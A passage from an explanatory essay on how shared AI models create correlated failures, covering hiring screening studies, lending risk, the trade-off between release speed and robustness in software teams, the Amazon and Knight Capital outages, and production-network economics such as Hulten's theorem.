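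Some shared errors do not depend on the case being decided. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models as reviewers of job applications. When the models had to choose between two résumés, all four picked the stronger one significantly more often if it came second. Two of them usually picked even the weaker résumé when it came second. An employer who showed all four models each pair in the same order might find that they agreed and conclude that they were judging merit. Showing just one model each pair in both orders would reveal the bias.

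The same study found that a given score out of 100 means different things depending on the model, so two models can also appear to disagree about an applicant when they would make the same decision.

After the Claude Code bug of March 2026, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty change again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was one test on one bug, and both models come from the same developer, so it is at most a hint that a more capable model can catch bugs that its predecessor missed.

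Comparing a firm's decisions with its own past is more useful than comparing them with its competitors'. Suppose each firm normally rejects 3% of its 2,000 daily invoices, or 60, and the faulty update raises this to 70. The daily count varies by about eight by chance, so one firm would need roughly a week to be confident that something had changed. Across all 500 firms, rejections rise from 30,000 to 35,000 a day, while chance variation is only about 170. Anyone who saw the combined figures would notice on the first day. Real counts vary more than this, for example at the end of the month, but combined figures would still reveal the change sooner. Usually nobody has these figures, because each firm sees only its own decisions and the provider may not know what firms did with the model's answers.

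### Lending on a shared misjudgement

A lending mistake can take years to discover. A borrower who got a loan too cheaply has no reason to complain, and the lender learns of its mistake only when such borrowers start to default. Suppose 20 lenders each grant 100 loans a day using the same model, which underestimates the risk of 1% of them. If defaults take two years (about 500 working days) to reveal the fault, the lenders will have made 20 × 100 × 1% × 500 = 10,000 mispriced loans.

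The Bank of England has warned about losses of this kind among lenders that share flawed model components or data. If such a flaw came to light, several important lenders could suffer losses together and lend less to households and businesses, or a loss of confidence could spread the trouble further. The Bank compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders and investors mispriced the risk in bundles of loans. That crisis is good evidence that a whole industry can misjudge the same risk for years, but it happened without modern AI, so it is not evidence that AI makes such misjudgments more likely.

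Competition is likely to correct these errors sooner when they make credit too expensive than when they make it too cheap. If a shared model overestimates the risk of lending to bakers, a lender with a different model can profit by offering them loans. If the shared model underestimates that risk, a lender that recognizes the error will charge a higher rate and lose customers. It will look badly run until the defaults begin, and its managers may decide to match its competitors' rates before then.

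It is unclear how close lenders are to this situation. In April 2025, the Bank of England described AI in credit risk management as still in its infancy overall, although some firms already used it to screen applicants, score them and set prices. Insurers, by contrast, widely used AI models for pricing and underwriting. About half of the financial firms in a 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, which makes a shared flaw harder to find before it causes losses.

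### Rejection by every employer at once

Hiring is where researchers have looked most directly for people harmed by a shared error. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors conjectured that if employers and other institutions build on the same data and foundation models, some people will get a bad result everywhere. They called this "outcome homogenisation". Their experiments supported only part of the conjecture. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing a foundation model did so only in some cases, according to elmerdata.

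Connor Toups and others, including Bommasani, then tested nine commercial models from 2020 to 2022, three each for text, images and speech. Stanford HAI, where several of them worked, describes the results in *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). In every group, the models all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than expected by chance. When one model improved, it did so mainly on cases the others already got right, so customers whom every product had failed gained little.

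Those systems did tasks such as recognising speech, and none chose employees. The newest measurement uses real hiring decisions. Bommasani and colleagues studied records from the vendor pymetrics, covering December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as attention to risk and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the client's current employees in the relevant job from random people in the pymetrics database. The models recommended about 58% of applicants for an average position, and employers usually rejected the rest without further review.

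Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would imply about 3%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% received none, compared with roughly 0.02% expected under independence. These comparisons are rough because people who apply to many positions may choose harder ones, but the researchers also firmly ruled out independence in a test that used each position's actual rejection rate.

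The models were mostly different from one another, so a shared model explains only a few of these cases. A shared input probably explains more. pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and used them for every application in that time, so someone who played badly once, perhaps because of a poor internet connection, could have that result used by every pymetrics employer they applied to. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, by contrast, the share of applicants without an interview was only a little higher when all models came from one company than when models were chosen at random.

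Bommasani and colleagues also scored 939 applicants with 495 of the vendor's models. Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. Because nobody applies to every job, the researchers limited each person to positions linked to their real applications through other applicants. Under that limit, people had to apply to 25 positions for fewer than one in 1,000 to get no recommendation. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. The average applicant in the data made only 1.24 applications through pymetrics, which means few came close to even ten there.

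It is less clear how much of this is error. Many offices will reject an applicant who is unsuited to office work, whoever does the screening, and the researchers had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The pattern of rejections in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the fictitious applicants were about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would lead separate employers to reject the same person. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much of the pattern at pymetrics comes from sharing a vendor.

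In the same data, the average across positions hid possible discrimination in some of them. American regulators look for possible discrimination when one group's selection rate falls below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.9, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of them fell below the threshold for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. About a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

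A new model can invalidate an earlier check for bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later with complete data either favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, or showed no gap. An employer that kept its correction for the old bias after updating the model could have made the new bias worse. Gao and colleagues also report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. They say virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. The claims are still allegations, but a single case like this can put many employers' decisions in question.

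Hedden and Raghavan doubt that rejection at the screening stage matters much in itself, since the number of jobs stays the same. They also dispute the claim that a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group. A shared algorithm is certain to exclude a group if every available algorithm ranks some group last, while a mixture might not. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one never excludes a whole group, whereas a mixture still can, because each employer may happen to prefer someone outside that group.

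The number of unemployed people doesn't measure how long each person stays unemployed. Suppose a tenth of applicants fail to get a job in each round of hiring. One in 1,000 will fail three times in a row if chance decides each round, but one in ten will if a shared model ranks the same people last every time. Unemployment is the same in both cases, but long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes the next employer less willing to hire.

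## Speed of change against robustness in AI-run organisations

Most of the outages and silent errors described so far began when someone changed a system that was working. An AI-run firm can make such changes much faster than a firm run by people, because AI systems can write the new software and a new instruction reaches every copy of a model at once. What this costs in robustness depends on three quantities:

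hours of failure = changes × share that fail × hours to recover

Suppose a firm makes 400 changes a month, 2% of them cause a failure, and each failure lasts an hour. The firm then has 8 hours of failure a month. If AI lets it make 2.09 times as many changes, as one software company did, and the same share cause failures, the total rises to 16.7 hours. To get back to 8 hours, the firm has to cut recovery time by 52%, from 60 minutes to about 29.

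The formula treats all hours of failure alike, although an hour of wrong payments usually costs more than an hour without invoice approval. It also covers only one organisation, so an hour of failure at an AI provider counts once, no matter how many customers it affects.

### Less time to test each version

Frequent releases also make failures more likely, because each version gets less testing. Suppose a new version of the invoice model has a fault that appears in one case in 10,000, and the firm first tries the version on a small group of suppliers. The chance of seeing a fault of frequency p at least once in n cases is

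1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that occurs with probability p per case, a test needs about 3 / p cases. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases, that is 30,000 cases. If the trial group produces 10,000 cases a day, the test takes three days, so a firm that releases a new version every day replaces each one before its test is complete.

| Time between releases | Trial cases per version | Chance of seeing the fault |
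|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 417 | 4% |
| 8 hours | 3,333 | 28% |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 63% |
| 3 days | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1 week | 70,000 | 99.9% |

When a firm releases a new version every day, a fault in Monday's version usually remains in Tuesday's, so the trial group will probably reveal it by Wednesday. But by then the firm has given Monday's version to all its suppliers, and its engineers have to work out which of three versions introduced the fault.

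One mistake may not show that a new version is worse than the old one. If the old version misjudges 1% of invoices and the new one misjudges 1.1%, the firm needs about 163,000 invoices on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Processing that many takes more than two weeks.

A firm could test the new version faster by running it on stored invoices, since a model can process 30,000 of them in about an hour. This works well for catching faults on familiar cases, but it doesn't test kinds of invoice that have never arrived before or show how suppliers will react to the new version's decisions.

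### What happened when software teams sped up

The best evidence on speed and robustness comes from studies of software development, where AI already does much of the work. People set the goals for the teams studied and still approved many of the changes, so none of these teams was an AI-run firm.

AI tools increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With the full range of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of edits), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

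If releases are the changes that can fail, a 30% rise in releases requires recovery time to fall by only 23%. But developers also wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. If the average effects can be combined, each release contained roughly twice as many commits and 13 times as many lines, making it harder to test and repair.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the people who still review and release the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, a very low value, which means that neither can easily replace the other. In a simple production function with this elasticity and equal weight on both inputs, doubling the code raises final output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. A firm that wants to go faster therefore gains most by reducing the remaining human work, much of which is checking.

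In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one company told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not explain all of this increase, as the paper's main estimate of its effect was a 1.46-fold rise. That estimate came from comparing developers before and after they adopted AI with colleagues in the same months.

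The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, engineers did not undo a larger share of merged changes than before. Reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold, while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. If reversals are a fair stand-in for failures, recovery time would have to fall by only 29% to keep the hours of failure constant. But He and colleagues did not measure incidents or recovery times, so nobody outside the company knows whether its hours of failure rose. The setting was also close to ideal, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

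Other projects show a similar but less clear decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with signs of it. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests a few prolific users account for it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls fleet operators fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

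Several studies found that AI tools leave code harder to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the programming tool Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The number of lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, and code complexity (a measure of how hard the code is to understand) rose by 41%. Both increases lasted, and further modelling suggested that they slowed later work.

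*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found the same pattern with coding agents. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and complexity by 35%. In 117 projects that already used an AI code editor, commits rose by only 3%, but complexity rose by 43%. Complexity in those 117 projects was already rising two months before the agents arrived, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

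Careful preparation may reduce the damage. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked again at the projects where an agent came first. Complexity rose by 27% in projects that stored written instructions for AI tools with the code, and by 53% in those that had none. Teams that write such instructions are probably also more careful in other ways. These studies on complexity share researchers and some data, so they do not independently confirm each other.

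Complex code does not necessarily fail, and studies that count how often code is reversed are more reassuring. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that 11.5% of those by people were reversed, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for an agent called Devin. Three other agents did not differ clearly from people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reversed Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, and the OpenHands agent's 34% more often. However, users choose which tasks to give an agent, and an agent given easy tasks would look reliable.

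The reversal rate is also a rough measure. For Claude Code, it is 10.5% in Kraishan's data and 1.1% in the other study. Part of the gap probably comes from Kraishan's method, which counts any reversal in the file that a pull request changed most, even if the reversal undid someone else's work.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) also found no robust rise in work on defects, and no clear increase in testing, after open-source projects adopted AI. On this evidence, the share of changes that fail has stayed roughly the same, at least for faults that people noticed within a few months. More changes would then mean more failures, and organisations would have to recover from each one faster to keep total disruption from rising.

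Surveys give a less favourable picture. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals every year. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. In 2025, with nearly 5,000 respondents, higher AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but people who used more AI still reported more instability, according to RedMonk (2025). DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the improvement was not huge and that the 2025 effects are in standard deviations. These can't be converted into hours of failure. DORA also counts recovery time as part of throughput, so faster recovery may have offset some of the instability.

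According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment in AI says firms should expect a temporary drop in productivity, partly because developers need time to check the extra code. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), cites the same report for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request. That number appears to come from Faros, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams, so it should not be treated as a DORA finding. It also doesn't fit the post's other figures. If incidents per pull request rose 3.4-fold and monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet the post describes teams that were getting more done.

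Most teams have not sped up enough to face this problem. CircleCI (2026), which sells tools for testing and releasing software, found that the average number of automated workflows its customers ran rose by 59% in a year, but the median team's rose by only 4%. The fastest 5% of teams went from 6.8 to 13.4 runs a day, and they are a better guide to what AI-run firms would do.

### The Amazon outages of March 2026

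In early March 2026, customers of Amazon's online shop could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". The following week, the Financial Times reported that an internal note described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the factors. The note described the incidents as having a "high blast radius", meaning each one disrupted a lot at once. The newspaper also reported that a senior vice president planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues.

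Amazon disputed much of this. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company said only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI-written code caused none of them. Amazon also called the meeting a regular weekly review and denied that junior engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the approval requirement as fact.

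According to Wharton, Amazon said that in the one AI-related incident, an AI agent inferred the wrong advice from an outdated internal wiki and an engineer followed it. A colleague who had worked on the system for years might have known that the page was out of date. Firms that change their systems faster will have more outdated pages unless they update their documentation at the same pace.

The case is weak evidence that AI makes large systems less reliable. The internal note suggests that some people at Amazon saw a pattern, but Amazon has good commercial reasons to play one down, and only it has the full records. Nobody has published the number of changes, the share that failed or the recovery times.

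### Losses at machine speed

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty software release that did not involve AI. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had written new code for handling customers' share orders, and a technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old, unused function, and a signal meant to start the new code started that function instead. The old function kept sending orders to the market without registering that they had already been filled.

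Knight's server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. A person placing an order every five seconds would have placed 540 in that time. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so even if it had recovered in five minutes, it would have lost about $50 million. The formula includes only the 45 minutes of failure, but for automated actions the loss per hour matters as much as the number of hours.

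Knight's first attempt at a fix made the problem worse. Engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started the old function too. The firm's systems had sent 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the trading stopped, the exchange let most of the trades stand. Knight needed a rescue from investors within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

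In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable, however careful people are, in systems that are both tightly coupled and interactively complex. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly follows the last, with little spare time or material and little chance to stop halfway. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. Perrow called these accidents normal because they are unavoidable in such systems, even if they are rare.

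AI-run firms are likely to become more tightly coupled. When a clerk approves an invoice in the afternoon and a colleague releases the payment the next morning, the delay gives people time to notice a mistake. Nobody designed it as a safety measure, and a firm that wants to save time will remove it. If an AI system approves the invoice and sends the money within a second, a fault can go through the whole process before anyone looks. Perrow warned that safety devices can themselves add complexity. A second AI system that checks the first, for example, is one more part that can fail.

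Other researchers have objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled but have very few serious accidents. They attribute this to constant training, overlapping checks, and letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Tight coupling therefore does not make disaster certain, but these organisations spend a great deal on people whose main job is to notice trouble, and firms that adopt AI to save labour are unlikely to do the same.

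### Why competition rewards speed

A firm gets most of the benefit of changing faster, but its customers, suppliers and lenders bear part of the cost if a change fails. Suppose the nth change a firm makes in a month is worth 1,000 − n dollars. Each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure that costs $30,000 in total, so its expected cost is $600. Society does best with 400 changes a month, because each one after that is worth less than $600. If others bear half of the damage, the firm counts only $300 of expected cost per change and makes 700 changes. The extra 300 changes cost society about $45,000 more than they are worth.

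Rivalry widens the gap. If $200 of each change's value is business taken from a competitor, the firm gains that money but society does not. The best number of changes for society then falls to 200, while the firm still makes 700.

Firms also struggle to learn from rare failures. Suppose half of an industry takes risks and grows by 10% a year, while the cautious half grows by 5%, and each fast firm has a 2% chance of ruin every year. If the failures are independent, about 18% of the fast firms will have failed within ten years, and managers can see what happened to them. If all the fast firms run on the same AI system and would fail from the same fault, there is an 82% chance that none of them will have failed by then. In that case, the fast firms would account for 61% of the industry's output, and the cautious firms would seem to have given up growth for nothing. The industry would still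 have a 2% chance of losing that 61% at once in the eleventh year.

Firms already press staff to use AI. He and colleagues give the examples of the e-commerce company Shopify, which made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. The company they studied counted merged pull requests, and its AI drive succeeded by that measure, but the measure did not reflect that nearly a third of the changes no longer had any human review.

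Competition also gives firms a strong reason to fix frequent faults that customers can see, because a shop whose checkout fails loses sales the same day. It does much less to prevent a fault that occurs once in twenty years, or one that hits every competitor at once.

### When frequent change makes a firm more robust

Many software engineers believe that speed and stability are compatible. They release small changes often, test each one automatically and undo it at once if something goes wrong. DORA's older surveys found that teams that released most often tended to have fewer failures, though this may be partly because skilled teams are good at both. @IT's *AI支援開発で「伸びるチーム」「崩れるチーム」を分ける7つの能力、Googleが分析* (2026) reports that DORA recommends small batches, frequent commits and reliable ways to restore an earlier version in its later work on AI.

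The argument for small releases is that they make recovery faster. Suppose a firm makes 100 changes a month and 2% of them contain a fault. It will have two faults a month whether it releases the changes together or one by one. If it releases all 100 together, engineers who test by repeatedly halving the list need about seven rounds to find a fault, and undoing the whole release would also remove 98 good changes. If it releases them one by one, the latest change is the likely cause of a failure, and undoing it affects nothing else. If releasing changes this way cuts recovery from five hours to one, the firm can make five times as many changes with the same total hours of failure.

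This is a good argument, and a firm that saves up its changes for fear of failure may well become less robust. But AI tools have so far tended to make changes larger. At the company with the 2.09-fold increase, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. In Kraishan's data, the median was 52 lines for people and 495 for Claude Code.

Quick reversal also helps only once somebody has noticed the fault, because recovery time includes the time to detect it. If a silent error runs for 20 days and engineers need an hour to undo the change, cutting that hour to a minute barely shortens the recovery. A firm that doubles its number of changes would have to halve its detection time to keep the total time it runs with such errors the same, which is much harder than automating the repair.

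Some actions cannot be undone. A firm can restore last week's software in minutes, but this does not bring back money it has sent to a stranger, data it has deleted or an applicant who took another job. Similarly, withdrawing the 2024 CrowdStrike update did not restart the machines that had already crashed. In such cases, how long the failure lasts hardly matters, and the firm has to prevent it or limit how much each version can do before people have checked it.

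Firms often can't reverse a change that their AI provider makes to a shared model. They can restore their own instructions and software, but these will still run on the new model. Fast change is therefore less dangerous when firms change their own systems, because they can undo their mistakes without waiting for the provider.

Finally, automated tests are a weaker safeguard when the same AI system writes both the code and the tests. Suppose tests by an independent author catch 80 of every 100 faulty changes, so 20 get through. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 faults come from misunderstanding what the change was supposed to do. An AI system that misunderstood the task will probably write a test that expects the wrong result, and the code will pass it. If all 40 of those faults get through and the tests still catch 80% of the other 60, the tests catch 48 faults and miss 52. The share of changes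 that pass their tests and then fail is 2.6 times as high.

In the missile-interceptor experiment described earlier, programs from different agents shared the same mistake about triangles, so tests from another company's model would not necessarily have caught it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of the tests only displayed what the program did, without checking it against a correct answer. Asking the agents for more tests did not significantly change the results.

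Generated tests can still be useful if something other than the model selects which ones to keep. Bhati describes a system at Meta that keeps a test only if it runs, passes reliably and covers code that existing tests miss. In a trial on Instagram's code, 75% of the tests ran, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests the system recommended. But a test that passes reliably may only confirm what the code already does, so this kind of filter protects better against later changes that break working code than against a misunderstanding in the original.

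## From failing firms to lost output across the economy

Hours of failure measure the damage inside one firm, but the economy's lost output also depends on what that firm's customers and suppliers can do without it. If a flour mill stops, bakeries run out of flour and farmers lose a buyer for their wheat. The bakeries then stop buying yeast, so the yeast maker loses sales even though it has never dealt with the mill. Economists call these linked purchases a production network, and they trace a shock through it using records of how much each industry buys from every other.

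### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a result that makes most of this tracing unnecessary when a shock is small:

change in output ≈ (industry's sales / GDP) × change in its productivity

Both changes are percentages. GDP is the value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Productivity is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour, materials and equipment.

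Suppose the mills in a country with a GDP of $100 million sell $4 million of flour a year, and their productivity falls by 1%. To make the same amount of flour, they need 1% more wheat, power and labour, which costs about $40,000. Those resources would have produced $40,000 worth of something else, so the country loses 0.04% of its GDP, which is 4% times 1%. The loss is the same whoever buys the flour. This holds if prices reflect what resources could produce elsewhere and the shock is too small to change those prices much.

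The formula uses each industry's total sales, including the part spent on materials, so the shares of all industries add up to more than 100% of GDP. If they add up to 200%, a 1% fall in productivity in every industry lowers output by 2%, because each industry produces less from its inputs and also pays more for them.

The theorem works well for a mild silent error. If firms with sales equal to half of GDP use a model whose update lowers their productivity by 0.5% for 20 of the year's 250 working days, the economy loses about 0.02% of annual GDP. Some of the damage to firms would not reduce output. When a firm pays a supplier twice, the supplier gains what the firm loses, and the economy loses only the work of correcting the mistake.

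### Inputs that buyers cannot replace

Electricity production and Walmart each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. By Hulten's theorem, a given fall in productivity at either one would reduce GDP by the same amount. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) uses this comparison to show why the theorem fails for large shocks. Shoppers who find Walmart closed can go to another shop, but most factories cannot run without power.

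Economists measure how easily buyers can replace one thing with another by the elasticity of substitution, θ. At zero, buyers need the two in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. The higher θ is, the more easily they can switch. In the simplest economy that Baqaee and Farhi analyse, industries don't buy from each other and workers can't change industry. If an industry with a share λ of all sales can supply only a fraction A of its normal amount, total output falls to this fraction of its normal level:

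[λ A^((θ − 1)/θ) + 1 − λ]^(θ/(θ − 1))

When θ is exactly 1, the expression becomes A^λ. The table applies it to an industry with 4% of sales.

| Elasticity of substitution θ | Output lost if supply falls by 10% | Output lost if supply falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 29% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% |

For a 10% shortage, the theorem's estimate of a 0.4% loss is nearly right unless buyers can replace almost none of what is missing. For a 50% shortage, the loss is more than ten times as large when the elasticity of substitution is 0.1 as when it is 1.

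Real elasticities seem to be low over short periods. Drawing on earlier estimates, Baqaee and Farhi set the elasticity at 0.001 between the different materials and services that firms buy, and at 0.5 between those inputs and a firm's own labour and equipment. For AI services, the elasticity probably depends on how long a firm has relied on them. A firm's invoice clerks can replace the AI system within hours if they still work there, but once the firm has dismissed them, the elasticity over a few days is close to zero.

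The loss of output also depends on whether workers can move to the industries that need them. In Baqaee and Farhi's model of 88 American industries, the difficulty of replacing inputs lowered average output by about 0.23% a year when workers could not change industry and by about 0.1% when they could.

During the oil shocks of the 1970s, for example, world production of crude oil fell about 13% below its trend between 1973 and 1980. Crude oil sales were 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, which by Hulten's theorem implies a loss of 0.23% of world output. But buyers could not do without oil, so they bid up its price, and by 1979 they were spending 7.6% of world GDP on it. Baqaee and Farhi correct for this by using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, which raises the estimated loss to 0.61%. The size of the oil shock is uncertain, but the correction multiplies the estimated loss by about 2.6 regardless.

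A higher price directs scarce oil to the buyers who need it most, but prices may not have time to adjust in the first days of a shortage. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, model this first phase. During it, firms keep the same suppliers, prices, workers and methods, and every customer's supply falls by the same percentage. The loss can then be as large as that percentage of the value of all final goods that use the input at any stage.

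Elliott and Jackson give the example of computer chips, a market of about $500 billion. In the long run, a 5% fall in chip makers' productivity costs about $25 billion, as Hulten's theorem predicts. In the short run, a 5% shortage stops 5% of the production of all goods that contain chips. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion. As prices adjust and firms find new suppliers, the loss falls towards the long-run figure.

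The same gap would appear if AI services stopped. Take a hypothetical economy where AI services have sales equal to 4% of GDP and firms cannot produce 30% of output without them. Suppose all of these services stop for three days, or 0.82% of a year. By Hulten's theorem, the first-order loss is 4% × 0.82%, or 0.033% of annual GDP. The loss from the output firms cannot produce is 30% × 0.82%, or 0.25%, before they make up any of it later. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, these losses are about $10 billion and $74 billion.

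The smaller figure is about right if firms can do most of the missed work on other days, so that the outage is equivalent to a slight reduction in the year's supply of AI services. The larger figure is right if each day's output depends on that day's service. The true loss would probably lie between them, depending on how much work can wait.

The dependent share is probably far below 30% today, since most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on productivity. This is weak evidence, though, because a firm can depend on AI without becoming more productive. If a firm replaces its clerks with an AI system that is no better and no cheaper, its productivity doesn't change, but its payments stop when the system fails.

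### One large supplier or one shared model

Independent shocks to individual firms mostly cancel out in a large economy. If an economy consists of a million firms of equal size and each firm's output varies by 10%, total output varies by only 0.01%.

In 2011 the economist Xavier Gabaix argued that some firms are so large that small firms' luck cannot offset their bad years. By Hulten's theorem, if a firm has sales of 4% of GDP and its productivity varies by 10%, that firm alone makes total output vary by 0.4%. In 2012 Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors traced such size to the production network. A firm has large sales when it supplies many others, which in turn supply many more. Baqaee and Farhi, who summarise both papers, add that sales fully measure a supplier's importance only when shocks are small.

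An AI provider could become one of these large firms, but a shared model can have the same effect even if every firm is small. If the shocks to the million small firms have a correlation of 0.01, total output varies by 1%, which is more than the variation caused by the firm with 4% of GDP. A regulator looking for firms with unusually large sales would miss this risk.

Sharing a model also makes it harder for customers of a failed firm to switch to a competitor, because the competitor may have failed too. Baqaee and Farhi note that buyers can usually replace one firm's product with a rival's, but not one industry's products with another's. Losing one firm therefore tends to reduce total output by less than Hulten's theorem implies, while losing a whole industry reduces it by more.

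Suppose ten hauliers each carry a tenth of a region's food and have 12% spare capacity. If one fails, the other nine can carry everything, so shops would still get their deliveries even if each of the ten failed on a different day. If all ten use the same AI system to dispatch their lorries and it fails, all the region's food deliveries stop.

Simultaneous failures in different industries can be less harmful than separate ones. A car maker that has no steering wheels today loses nothing more if its tyres also fail to arrive, but it loses a second day's production if the tyres fail to arrive on another day. Baqaee and Farhi's formula for joint shocks includes both effects. A common-cause failure is therefore most harmful when it stops competitors, which often buy the same AI product because many products serve a single industry.

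Elliott and Jackson similarly find that the short-run loss reaches its upper limit when a shock hits every producer of an input and all the firms in an industry depend on the same inputs. The loss is smaller if some customers have an unaffected supplier or a production method that doesn't need the missing input. They also show that when transport becomes cheap enough, production concentrates in the lowest-cost places, which makes disruptions rarer but larger. AI services cost almost nothing to transport, so they may concentrate even more than goods do.

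### Why a sound network can fail abruptly

A supply network can also collapse when many links weaken slightly, even if no large supplier fails. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) models firms that each need m different inputs and have n possible suppliers for each input. Each link to a supplier works with probability x and may fail because a delivery is late or the supplier misunderstood the order. A firm can produce only if it gets every input from at least one supplier that can itself produce.

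If each supplier can produce with probability r, it delivers with probability x r, and all n suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − x r)ⁿ. The chance that the firm can produce is therefore

[1 − (1 − x r)ⁿ]ᵐ

The calculation begins with firms that need no special inputs and can always produce. Their customers' chance of producing becomes r in the next step of the chain, and so on. The table gives the results when each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each input.

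| Chance that each link works | Firms able to produce after 5 steps | After 10 steps | In a very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | 0% |
| 75% | 47% | Almost none | 0% |

In a ten-step supply chain, lowering each link's chance of working from 90% to 85% stops another tenth of the firms, and a further drop to 80% stops almost half. In a very long chain, 79% of firms can still produce if that chance is just above about 84.4%, but none can if it is below. At 85%, the network would look sound because most firms have a second supplier when one link fails.

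Elliott and colleagues suggest several events that could weaken many links at once, including a decline in the institutions that enforce contracts, tighter credit and the delays of the Covid pandemic. If AI systems place orders, check deliveries and release payments throughout the economy, a faulty update that spoils a few orders in every hundred could do the same.

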